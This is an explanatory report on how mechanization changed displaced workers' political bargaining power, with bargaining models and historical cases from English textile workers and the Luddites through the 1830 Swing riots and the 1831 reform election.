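# How mechanization changed the political bargaining power of displaced workers

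## Why being needed at work can give people political influence

Mechanization is the use of machines to do work that people did by hand. Since the late eighteenth century, it has replaced most of the labor in spinning, weaving, threshing, picking cotton and loading ships, and much of the labor in factory assembly. Besides affecting wages and employment, it has political effects. When an employer or a government needs workers, their demands can be hard to refuse, and a machine that does their work can make refusing easier. Some groups lost their influence along with their work, others kept it for generations afterwards, and a few gained rights they had lacked while landowners still depended on them.

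Political bargaining power is a group's ability to get the laws, spending or rights it wants because others would lose something by refusing. A group can also get its way because the public pities it or a minister agrees with it, but that kind of influence does not depend on whether anyone needs the group's labor.

### Acts that cost somebody something

Workers can stop production, riot, leave, vote, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Each act gives them political influence only if a particular person or institution loses by it, and who loses depends on the act.

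A strike hurts an employer who cannot get the output elsewhere. For several decades of the twentieth century, this leverage was the basis of a political settlement as well as an industrial one. The legal scholars Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund write in Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025) that workers accepted managers' authority and fewer disputes in return for economic security, a fairer share of resources and "a kind of civic respect in the polity." Unions now organize just 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States.

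Workers who quit hurt an employer who would struggle to replace them, but not one with other applicants waiting. People without jobs can still riot, which harms property owners and the government. One theory of how the vote spread in Europe is that rulers extended it because they feared revolt. A vote gives people influence where it might change who holds office.

Taxes and military service can give people direct influence over the state. *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (Ross 2004) traces representative government to early modern Europe, when monarchs had to give up some authority to parliaments in exchange for the ability to raise new taxes. *Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues) treats the right to vote as one of several concessions governments can make to compensate people who risk their lives for the country. Pensions are another, and the first large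 public pension system in the United States paid Civil War veterans and their families.

When a machine replaces workers on a farm or in a factory, it first weakens their power to strike or threaten to leave. It doesn't directly affect their votes or the state's need for soldiers, and it reduces the tax they pay only if their earnings fall. AI could go further, since *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that it could make the state itself less reliant on citizens for revenue and security.

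### A wage bargain, with and without a machine

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day and could earn 40 with another employer. The 40 is the worker's outside option, meaning the best alternative if the two sides reach no agreement. The employer's outside option is zero, because nothing gets made without this worker. Agreement is therefore worth 60 more than disagreement. If the two sides split that 60 equally, the worker earns 70 (40 plus 30) and the employer keeps 30. If other employers paid 60, the wage here would be 80. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules* gives the textbook explanation that when workers have a better alternative, owners must offer them a larger share to keep them.

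Now someone sells a machine that does the same work for 70 a day. The employer could buy it, dismiss the worker and keep 30, so the employer's outside option is now 30. By agreeing, the two gain only 30 (100, less the worker's outside option of 40 and the employer's 30). The worker gets half of that gain, 15, on top of the 40, so the wage falls to 55 even though the employer has not bought the machine.

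If the work brings in 100 and a machine can do it for 30, the employer can keep 70 without the worker and will pay the worker at most 30. The worker can earn 40 elsewhere, so no wage suits both and the job ends.

As long as the machine costs between 40 and 100, the wage is halfway between the machine's cost and the worker's outside option, so it no longer depends on the worker's output. If the worker and the machine both became twice as productive and the machine still cost 70, the wage would stay at 55. Without the machine, doubling the worker's productivity would have raised the wage to 120.

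There is evidence that the threat of automation alone can lower wages. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, studied American industries over two decades, using the price of computing equipment as a proxy for the cost of automating. When that price fell, real wages declined more in the industries more exposed to automation, even though vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more there. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used an index of how easily machines could do each job and found that the mere possibility of automation lowers American wages, most of all where unions are strong. The example shows how stronger bargainers can lose more. With the machine, the wage of a worker who can claim three quarters of the gain from agreement falls from 85 to 62.50, while that of a worker who can claim only a quarter falls from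 55 to 47.50.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of an equal split, though. In a rival account of bargaining, an outside option changes the wage only if it beats what the person would have got anyway. Suppose the two sides would otherwise halve the 100. The worker's 40 elsewhere is then irrelevant, and so is a machine that costs 70, since it would leave the employer with 30 when the bargain already yields 50. Only a machine cheaper than 50 lowers the wage. Under both accounts, a machine costing 30 ends the job, but only under the first can a machine costing more than 50 lower the wage without being bought.

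The best test of the worker's side of the bargain supports the sceptics. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria and found that wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefit. The standard equal-gains model predicts 24 to 48 cents. The result concerns income without a job and leaves open how wages respond to a rival employer's offer or a cheaper machine, but it is a good reason to treat 55 as an illustration of direction, not a forecast.

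### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named two responses to a worsening situation, and social scientists still use his terms. Exit means leaving a place or an employer. Voice means staying and pressing for change, by petition, protest or strike. Hirschman set out his scheme in words, and *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) turns it into a game-theoretic model that can be solved.

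In one model, a government takes a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can accept the loss and get 0, leave and get E, or protest, which lowers the citizen's payoff by c. If the citizen protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the protest. If it ignores the protest, the citizen then chooses whether to leave or stay. A citizen who stays is worth L to the government, in votes, investment or legitimacy.

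The solution comes from working backward. If E is zero or less, the citizen will stay whatever happens, so the government ignores the protest and has both the benefit and the citizen. If E is above zero, a citizen whose protest fails will leave. The government then compares L, which it gets by giving way, with 1, which it gets by refusing. It gives way only when L is greater than 1. Voice therefore works under two conditions together: the citizen can credibly leave, and the government would miss the citizen more than it values what it took. (A citizen with a very good exit, where E is greater than 1 minus c, will not bother to protest at all.)

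If a landowner takes the government's place in the model, a machine lowers L, the value to the landowner of workers staying. A farm worker with a cousin in the city and the train fare can still credibly threaten to leave, but will get nothing from a landowner who no longer cares who leaves. If machines also remove jobs in the places the worker might go, E, the value of leaving, falls too.

East Germany illustrates the other condition. Its citizens had mostly stayed quiet, and most observers thought the regime was stable. Then the border between Hungary and Austria opened in May 1989 and gave them a way to leave.

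The game assumes that the government suffers the damage from a protest whether or not it gives way, so the damage does not affect its decision. This assumption does not fit a strike or a wave of riots that will continue until somebody concedes, so the game probably understates what people with no exit can achieve.

### Pay, power over the employer and influence on the state

People often confuse workers' pay, their power over their employer and their influence on the state. Power over the employer is the ability to change what happens at work, including who gets hired and how fast the line runs. Influence on the state is the ability to change laws and public spending. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) makes much the same division into spheres of exchange, production and politics. It matches each with a typical organization, pairing exchange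 with unions, production with works councils (elected bodies of employees within a firm), and politics with political parties.

Wright also distinguishes structural power, which comes from workers' position in the economy, from associational power, which comes from their organizations. Workers have structural power when, for instance, the labor market is tight or a stoppage would halt an industry. The wage example involves only structural power. Mechanization can destroy that power quickly, while unions and party branches survive at least for a while.

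The threat of automation can weaken workers' individual bargaining power while giving them a reason to organize. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) found that the average German manufacturing plant paid workers 79 cents of each euro of revenue that an extra worker brought in. Exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs, but only in areas of East Germany with weaker unions. Byambasuren also cites American evidence that people who fear losing their jobs to automation are more likely to want to join a union.

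Job counts can miss a loss of bargaining power. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares American office occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. Median hourly wages fell 4.9 percent in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. The rate of direct moves from one job to another fell by more than a quarter, and workers' departures became less sensitive to pay. Workers had worse options for leaving, which gave their employers more room to set wages.

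### Measuring influence

Researchers cannot observe bargaining power directly, so they infer it from laws passed, public spending received, seats won in a legislature, and violence suffered at the hands of the state or employers. Each of these measures can mislead. A law may go unenforced, and public spending may reward loyalty to a local boss rather than respond to pressure. Seats depend on electoral rules as well as on voters. Italy's 1912 reform tripled the electorate, but Larcinese finds in *Enfranchisement and Representation* that left-wing reformers won a larger share of the vote without gaining seats in parliament. Whether a study found that their influence had grown would therefore depend on whether it counted votes or seats.

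Violence is especially hard to interpret as evidence of political influence. When troops fire on a crowd, it suggests both that the government can refuse the crowd's demands and that it sees the crowd as a threat. Calm is just as hard to interpret, because a government may depend heavily on its citizens and still ignore them if they cannot leave, and such citizens have little reason to protest.

Wages are a poor measure of workers' political bargaining power, although they are convenient because statistical offices publish them every year. An unorganized worker without a vote can earn good money in a boom, and wages can rise while workers as a class receive a shrinking part of national income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) presents estimates for twelve industrialized economies which imply that technology that cut labor's share would raise wages in all of them. The paper also warns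 that democratic government may become less stable if workers own little of the capital. It gives Norway as a counterexample, where the state invests oil revenue in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens.

### Displaced workers, hired workers and owners

In this report, displaced workers are people whose jobs or tasks machines took over, whether or not they found other work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) instead counts Americans aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. It counts these losses whether or not machines caused them, and it leaves out workers who kept their jobs at lower pay, such as a weaver whose wage was halved.

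Of the 3.3 million displaced workers who between 2023 and 2025 lost a job they had held for at least three years, 66.1 percent had work again in January 2026, 18.3 percent were looking for work, and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before. Only 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 had found work.

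Finding another job matters politically because it lets displaced workers strike and gives the government wages to tax. Workers who stay jobless are left mainly with voting, protesting and moving away.

Ownership makes an even bigger difference. Wright's simplified scheme defines workers as employees who neither own nor control the capital used in production. A hired hand and a farmer may both stop walking behind the plow when a tractor arrives, but the farmer owns the tractor and the land and keeps the income from both. The tractor reduces the need for the farmer's labor, but it doesn't make the farmer poorer or easier to ignore.

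The groups in the main historical cases differed in whether they could vote and whether they could leave. Sharecroppers, in the fourth row, worked a landowner's plot for a share of the crop.

| Group | Place | Years | Machine | Could they vote? | Could they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile workers | English Midlands and North | 1810s | Wide knitting frames, shearing frames, power looms | Very few | Within Britain; the law barred skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 |
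| Farm laborers | Southern and eastern England | 1830–1831 | Threshing machines | Almost none | Legally yes, but poor relief came from the home parish |
| Union coal miners and dockworkers | United States | 1950s–1960s | Coal-loading machines; shipping containers | Mostly | Yes, often at the cost of seniority |
| Sharecroppers and other cotton workers | US South | 1930s–1960s | Tractors, mechanical cotton pickers | Most Black workers could not | Yes, to towns and to northern and western cities |
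| Black farm workers who stayed | US South | After 1965 | Mechanical cotton pickers, with chemical weedkillers | Yes, under the Voting Rights Act of 1965 | Yes |
| Farm owners | United States and western Europe | 1920s onward | Tractors, combine harvesters | Yes | Yes, by selling or renting out the land |
| Factory workers | United States and western Europe | 1990s onward | Industrial robots | Yes, if citizens | Legally yes, though moving is costly |

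## Textile workers who petitioned and broke machines without a vote

Before 1832 fewer than one in ten men in Britain could vote, and textile workers were rarely among them. Parliament also banned unions with the Combination Act of 1799 and a slightly milder act in 1800, repealed both in 1824 and imposed new restrictions the next year, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. Workers whose trades were mechanizing could petition, strike illegally or damage property.

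### Hand spinners

Until the 1770s, women all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton on wheels at home and fitted the work around farm jobs. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. Machines took over most of this work within a few decades, starting with cotton. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and the power-assisted mules of the mid-1790s cut it to 300.

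Nobody kept unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared what travelers and parish officials wrote about women's work. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834, when 1,563 parishes answered a government survey on poor relief, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. No place covered by both sources reported spinning in 1834. Textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Without spinning, many families had no earnings from women in the months when farms did not need them.

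Lancashire crowds broke spinning machines between 1778 and 1780, but they spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee in 1780 that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and that the patent machines were mostly in those of the rich. A booklet published that year proposed taxing the machines. Parliament neither taxed nor restricted them, and protest against spinning machinery became rare.

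*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes an older explanation for why displaced spinners protested little: the growing weaving trade soon took in anyone the machines displaced. That probably holds for cotton spinners in Lancashire, but it fits poorly with the 1834 survey for the rest of the country, where wool and flax spinners lost their work later and had no weaving boom nearby. The way the work was organized seems a better explanation there. A spinner worked alone, part of the year, for several employers, and she lost her income over several winters of dwindling work, with no single dismissal to protest against. Women did protest where they were closer together. In the French textile town of Troyes, hundreds of female spinners gathered in 1791 to oppose the jennies and kept them out of use.

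### The Luddites

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire made stockings and lace on about 25,000 hand-operated frames, with roughly one knitter to a frame. The frame was an old machine, and the knitters objected to low pay and to their employers' use of "cut-ups," cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide cloth. High food prices and the loss of export markets during the war with Napoleon added to their hardship, and an account of the Luddites from Murray State University treats both as bigger threats to textile workers than machines.

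Horn (2005) recounts in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* that, from February 1811, bands claiming to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd destroyed about 1,000 frames in at least 100 attacks. Woollen workers in Yorkshire began breaking machines in January 1812, and cotton weavers in Lancashire attacked power-loom mills that April. These first outbreaks did perhaps £100,000 of damage, and smaller waves followed until early 1817.

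The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Under UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act*, dated 20 March 1812, anyone who broke a knitting frame "shall suffer Death." Because many knitters rented their frames and kept them at home, the Act also threatened householders with fines and prison if they failed to report an attack within 48 hours. Before the bill passed, one opponent warned the Commons that a hanging law would make witnesses even less willing to come forward. The minister who had proposed it then said he offered it "not in the certainty, but in the hope" of ending the disturbances, according to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*. Parliament replaced death with transportation to the colonies in a second *Frame Breaking Act* in 1813, then restored the death penalty in 1817. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813, seventeen of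 them at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

Gravenor Henson and a committee of knitters also lobbied Parliament, spending more than five months promoting a bill to regulate knitters' bargains with their employers and ban one kind of cheap article. The Commons passed it, but the Lords rejected it in a single afternoon on 24 July 1812. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, praised the committee's intentions but opposed its principle, saying that "it was to machinery that we owed our superiority in commerce." Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) records the debate.

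### Handloom weavers and the minimum wage

Mechanization at first made cotton weavers better off. Cheap machine-spun yarn increased the demand for weavers, and until the 1810s almost all of them worked on handlooms, mostly at home. Allen (2016) argues in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that weavers' high earnings helped to end this prosperity by making even a poor machine profitable. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, worked at about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. It made money because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, its operators were women on lower pay, and a new machine prepared the yarn for it.

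These are the figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collect for the cotton trade:

| | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Weekly handloom earnings (old pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Almost none | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 100,000 | 75 |

Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. Weavers' earnings varied a lot because employers paid by the piece, but several independent sources agree that those earnings collapsed.

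The timing suggests that power looms were not the only cause of the fall in handloom weavers' earnings. By Allen's estimates, a power loom of 1820 ran about as fast as a handloom but for longer hours, so the 14,150 power looms could have done the work of perhaps 25,000 handloom weavers, about a tenth of the trade. Yet earnings had already fallen by more than half. Employers may have used the prospect of power looms to push rates down. Easy entry to the trade and wartime interruptions to exports probably mattered more before 1820, and the power loom did most of its harm afterwards.

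The weavers wanted a legal minimum wage. On 19 May 1808 George Rose, a minister, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill that would fix a minimum rate for each piece of cloth. He said he was acting at the weavers' request and with their employers' consent, but had no faith in the principle himself. Hansard, the published record of debates, shows speaker after speaker opposing him. Davies Giddy, a Cornish member, said that excessively high wages had once drawn too many people into weaving, and that a minimum would draw in more. Sir Robert Peel, a leading cotton manufacturer and father of the later prime minister, blamed closed foreign markets and predicted mass dismissals. Rose gave up the same day without introducing a bill.

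Lancashire weavers petitioned again in February 1809, and the Commons let the petition lie on the table. In 1811 a committee rejected further petitions from Lancashire and Scotland, in a report printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*. The committee opposed any interference with wages. It also opposed any grant of public money, which it said would raise "expectations unbounded in extent."

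Two select committees examined the weavers' case in 1834 and 1835, and this time they recommended legislation. On 28 July 1835 John Maxwell, the member for Lanarkshire, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill. He cited a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797, enough to buy 281 pounds of flour. In 1834 the same weaver worked longer hours for 5½ shillings, enough to buy 81 pounds. More than 112,000 people had petitioned. Poulett Thomson, president of the Board of Trade, answered that if wages were fixed in one trade, they would have to be fixed in all of them. Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers* records that the House refused permission by 129 votes to 41.

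Maxwell's supporters pointed out that Parliament applied the principle selectively. One asked whether the House had not already protected landowners by setting a minimum price on corn. Another, William Gillon, recalled that Parliament had voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery, and offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers.

Some employers supported the weavers throughout. In 1827, master manufacturers in Norwich joined more than 10,000 weavers in asking for legally binding wages, according to Hansard's *Regulation of Wages*. Respectable firms disliked being undercut by rivals who paid less, so on this question the weavers had to persuade a legislature that lost nothing by refusing, rather than defeat their employers.

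### Why no strike could stop the cloth

In 1815, cotton merchants could get cloth from about 200,000 weavers, most of whom worked in scattered homes and small workshops. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment. If one village stopped work, merchants could send their orders to another, and the families who had stopped had no strike fund to live on.

Falling pay did not drive weavers out of the trade either. In the good years they reportedly worked four days a week. By the 1830s they worked six, for 14 to 16 hours a day, and the extra cloth must have helped to hold prices down. Historians have blamed obstinacy for their staying, since many hated the idea of factory discipline. But factory weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, most of them not grown men, and Maxwell told the Commons that unions in other trades kept weavers out for fear of being dragged down to their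 level.

The power loom spread slowly because it improved slowly. Its effective speed rose from 35 passes of the shuttle a minute in 1803 to about 65 by 1820, 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860, and its use moved from coarse cloth to finer grades. So at any moment most weavers still had work and only some faced direct competition. The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) adds in *The machine breakers* that employers tended to install machines in good times, when other jobs were available and few people objected. By the next slump a new workforce was running the machines, and hand workers could no longer put pressure on employers by withholding their labor.

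### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of the time, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor." Two years later he retracted this claim in a new chapter of the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo's main example starts with a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages for workers who produce £15,000 of goods, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine, so the year's output is a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. Taking his usual £2,000 from the goods leaves £5,500 for wages, less than half the original amount, while his profit is unchanged. Ricardo thought that savings out of cheaper production could restore demand for labor in time, and he did not want to discourage machines.

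Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress helped to change Ricardo's mind, although they concede that nobody has found the moment when it happened. (He had already read and rejected a similar argument by John Barton in 1817.) They combine Ricardo's point with one from E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) described how the factory took away weavers' control over their time. In their account, workers gain from new machines if the technology creates enough new tasks and workers have enough power to claim a share. Neither condition held in the 1810s. Weavers had no vote, and the law banned their unions, though the same ban was not enforced against employers. Factory owners in the same district informally agreed not to hire each other's workers, so even quitting was of limited use.

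The rival explanation for workers' later gains is economic growth. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1770 and 1840 while ordinary workers gained little. In the 1840s, new and better-paid jobs appeared and workers acquired the skills for them. Frey agrees that the Luddites failed because they lacked political clout, but he attributes the end of the long stagnation to jobs and skills.

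Economic historians still dispute how bad the stagnation was. Estimates of real wage growth across the economy between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the wage and price series. Historians broadly agree that pay grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. Most working men still had no vote then, and unions had little legal protection, so political power is very unlikely to have started the rise. Railways and new industries are a much more likely cause. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves date widespread new tasks to after 1850.

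The recovery came too late for the weavers, though. Someone who was 25 in 1806 was nearly 60 when wages generally began to climb. A vote could hardly have saved their trade. Opponents of the minimum wage were probably right that, once power looms were good, a high legal rate for handwoven cloth would have sent orders to the factories sooner. But that objection does not apply to grants, pensions or help with moving, and Parliament refused the weavers money too. A vote might have mattered most in winning that kind of aid.

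### Did machine breaking work?

Hobsbawm argued that much machine breaking was "collective bargaining by riot" and had nothing to do with hating machines. Where people worked in scattered cottages, smashing equipment guaranteed that work would stop, and it hurt employers who could easily sit out a strike. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that one hosiery firm was vulnerable to an ordinary strike because its men mostly owned their frames. Most other firms controlled their workers by renting frames to them, and he thought breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce these firms.

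Destroying employers' property often won workers concessions in the eighteenth century. West of England weavers broke into employers' houses and cut cloth from the looms in 1726 and 1727. Ministers scolded the employers for provoking the weavers and helped the men to petition, and Parliament sanctioned an agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. Northumberland miners burned pit machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable raise. As late as 1829, a colliery manager told a Lords committee that cutting miners' pay would put the mines at risk. The state was fairly neutral in the early disputes but had stopped being so by 1812.

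The Luddites gained little. Nottingham knitters briefly won higher wages and an end to cut-ups, and Yorkshire finishers kept shearing frames out for a time in 1812. Lancashire weavers smashed about 1,000 power looms in 1826, but the national total still rose about sevenfold between 1820 and 1833.

Machine breaking delayed machines more convincingly in the West of England woollen trade. Shearmen there, skilled workers who finished the cloth, attacked mills between 1799 and 1802 to stop gig mills, which raised the nap mechanically. These did not return until after 1815, and a petition of 1816 complained that they were now increasing "Every Day." Horn regards this as one of the few clear successes in English industry, along with an attack in Leicester in 1787 that seems to have held up mechanized spinning for a generation. The shearmen had unusual advantages, since they were few, skilled and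 organized. Their region was also losing the woollen trade to Yorkshire, so it is hard to know how much of the delay was their doing and how much was employers with little reason to invest. (Farm laborers who broke threshing machines in 1830 may have done best of all.)

Horn argues that French employers feared revolution, while English ones trusted the army. In the summer and autumn of 1789, crowds in and around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. In Troyes, a crowd killed the mayor that September, partly because he had favored machines. The next day the city banned mechanized spinning, although the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Manufacturers there dropped plans to buy new equipment and did not invest heavily again for about a decade. In Saint-Étienne, a crowd burned the workshop of a metalworking entrepreneur, who later moved his fork-making to the Vosges, in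 north-eastern France, where metalworkers accepted machines.

Other historians, including Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, concluded that French workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to mechanization. War, blockade and shortages of raw materials also slowed French industry. The best evidence for Horn's view is a letter from Troyes manufacturers saying that riots had put them off buying machines, but they wrote it while asking the National Assembly for money, which gave them a reason to stress the riots. The ban is harder to dismiss. Officials imposed it just after seeing what a crowd could do, which suggests that riots could stop a machine when the authorities feared losing control of the town.

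### From wage petitions to the Charter

As Parliament kept refusing them, the weavers moved from demanding better wages to demanding representation. The shift was already clear in 1819, when perhaps 60,000 people, many from weaving districts, gathered in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

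Chartism, the mass movement for the vote that began in 1838, drew heavily on handloom weavers in Lancashire, Yorkshire and Scotland. In the People's Charter, its supporters asked for votes for all adult men, secret ballots, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for members of Parliament, and an end to the property requirement for members. Thomas Attwood, who had voted for Maxwell's bill in 1835, presented the first national petition in 1839 with about 1.3 million signatures. The Commons declined to consider it by 235 votes to 46. A second petition, with more than 3 million signatures, lost by 287 to 49 in 1842, and a third failed in 1848. By then power looms did most cotton weaving, and only about 40,000 or 50,000 handloom weavers remained in the trade.

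## Farm riots in 1830 and the widening of the British vote

In the autumn of 1830, farm laborers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks, demanded money from farmers and smashed threshing machines. Threshing machines caused many of the riots, and the riots probably helped the reformers win the election that made the Great Reform Act possible. The Act, which became law in June 1832, changed the rules for electing the House of Commons for the first time in nearly two centuries, but it still left the laborers without a vote.

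### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Laborers did it with a flail, a stick that swings from a long handle, during the winter months when farms had little other work for them. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) cites an estimate that threshing supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury estimated that the 23 barns in his parish, which had no machines, could keep at least fifteen men threshing until May.

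Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but prices fell, and farmers bought many more of them after 1810. According to the December 2019 version of *Rage against the Machines*, a worker with a horse-driven machine threshed about five times as much grain as a worker with a flail. Water power raised this to about ten times, though that figure comes from only three machines. Farmers used horses, women and boys to run the machines, so the men who lost their winter threshing got no new skilled work. In a government survey of 1834, unemployment among farm laborers was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was about 2 points wider for each recorded machine.

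The riots began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in November and were mostly over by the following spring. Historians have catalogued roughly 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and in the second half of 1830 alone the rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. Farmers, landowners and clergymen received threatening letters from a fictitious "Captain Swing," and the riots took his name. The journalist William Cobbett thought the name came from the swinging part of the flail.

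### Did the machines cause the riots?

People at the time and historians since have blamed the Swing riots on bad harvests, Irish immigration, stingy poor relief and news of the July revolution in Paris. *Rage against the machines*, a policy brief by Caprettini and Voth (2018), quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who thought that the part played by fear of machinery "has been greatly exaggerated." Rioters often asked farmers to destroy their own machines, and broke them when the farmers refused. This shows that the rioters objected to the machines, but not that places with machines rioted more than they would have without them.

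To count threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, almost all for farms whose sale or lease included one. They added the machines listed in official surveys of agriculture, which gave them a count for each of 9,674 parishes, the small districts that administered poor relief. At least one riot broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one.

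That comparison could mislead, because something else about a parish might have attracted both machines and riots, or farmers might have avoided buying machines where they already feared their workers. So Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Wheat was the only grain that early machines threshed profitably, and it was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes on heavy soil had less reason to buy a machine. Otherwise they were much like parishes on light soil in population density, share of workers in farming, spending on the poor and frequency of riots before 1830.

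In the simple comparison, each extra machine in a parish went with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The instrumental estimate, which uses soil type, is that each extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more. Other things equal, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.218 fewer riots and 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with no heavy soil, and dividing the first difference by the second gives 6.4.

The divisor is small mainly because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of these. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, the true difference between heavy and light parishes was nearer 0.31 machines, and the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is rough, but 0.7 is far more plausible than 6.4. The same gaps in the records lower the simple estimate, because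 many parishes counted as having no machine had one, and their riots make the machineless group look more riotous than it was. Farmers' caution in restless places lowers it further. The soil comparison also draws on parishes that bought machines because they grew a lot of wheat, where threshing had employed the most men.

Soil could have affected riots in ways other than through machines. But these would have to account for about three-quarters of the difference in riots before the effect of machines became statistically doubtful, and nobody has proposed any that strong. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but how many riots each machine caused is much less certain.

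The link between machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes at the median distance from 15 such towns. Each recorded machine went with about 0.54 more riots in the more distant half, compared with 0.17 in the nearer half. Laborers who could walk to a factory town seem to have left for work there instead of rioting. The link was nearly three times as strong where landowners had enclosed more land. Enclosure turned common land, where laborers had often kept a cow or a few sheep, into private fields. These are simple correlations, since soil predicts machines too weakly within half the sample. Parishes near factories also differed from remote ones in other ways. For example, farmers there presumably had to pay more to keep their men, with or without a machine.

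### The election of 1831

Two loose factions dominated the House of Commons. The Whigs wanted to give the vote to more property owners and seats to the growing industrial towns, while the Tories opposed any change. A Whig, Earl Grey, became prime minister in November 1830, just as the riots peaked. On 22 March 1831 his reform bill passed its second reading by 302 votes to 301. A majority of one was too small to get a bill through the House of Lords, so Grey asked the king to dissolve Parliament. The general election that spring was close to a referendum on reform. The Whigs and a few Radicals, who wanted much wider reform but voted with the Whigs, increased their share of English seats from 42.9 percent after the 1830 election to 56.6 percent.

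At most 3 percent of the English population could vote, but many voters had seen the riots up close. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farms, and in the county seats the voters were mainly tenant farmers. In many places a large landowner chose the member of Parliament.

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared these counts with the reformers' share of seats in 1831, allowing for each constituency's 1826 vote, economy, patrons and voting rules. Each additional nearby riot was associated with a gain of 0.47 percentage points for the reformers. They estimate that the riots raised the reformers' share from 42.9 to 48.1 percent. They describe this 5.2-point gain as about half of the reformers' total increase, but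 it is 38 percent of the 13.7-point total.

Aidt and Franck's other methods give much bigger effects. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots explained roughly three-quarters of the gain. They also used an instrumental variable, the walking time by road from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first riots. The unrest spread along the main roads as laborers saw or heard what others were doing, so a constituency's distance from Sevenoaks affected how many riots it had. By this method, each riot added about 2.5 points. The average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, which would mean about 24 points, more than the entire gain. That implies the reformers would have lost a lot of ground without the riots, which seems unlikely. The estimated size of the effect also becomes unreliable once Aidt and Franck allow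 for latitude and longitude, which leave little of the variation in walking time.

The case for some effect is still strong. The 1830 riots near a constituency do not predict how it voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and earlier riots, from 1793 to 1822, do not predict how it voted in 1831. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no difference either. So something that happened nearby between the 1830 and 1831 elections changed how these people voted.

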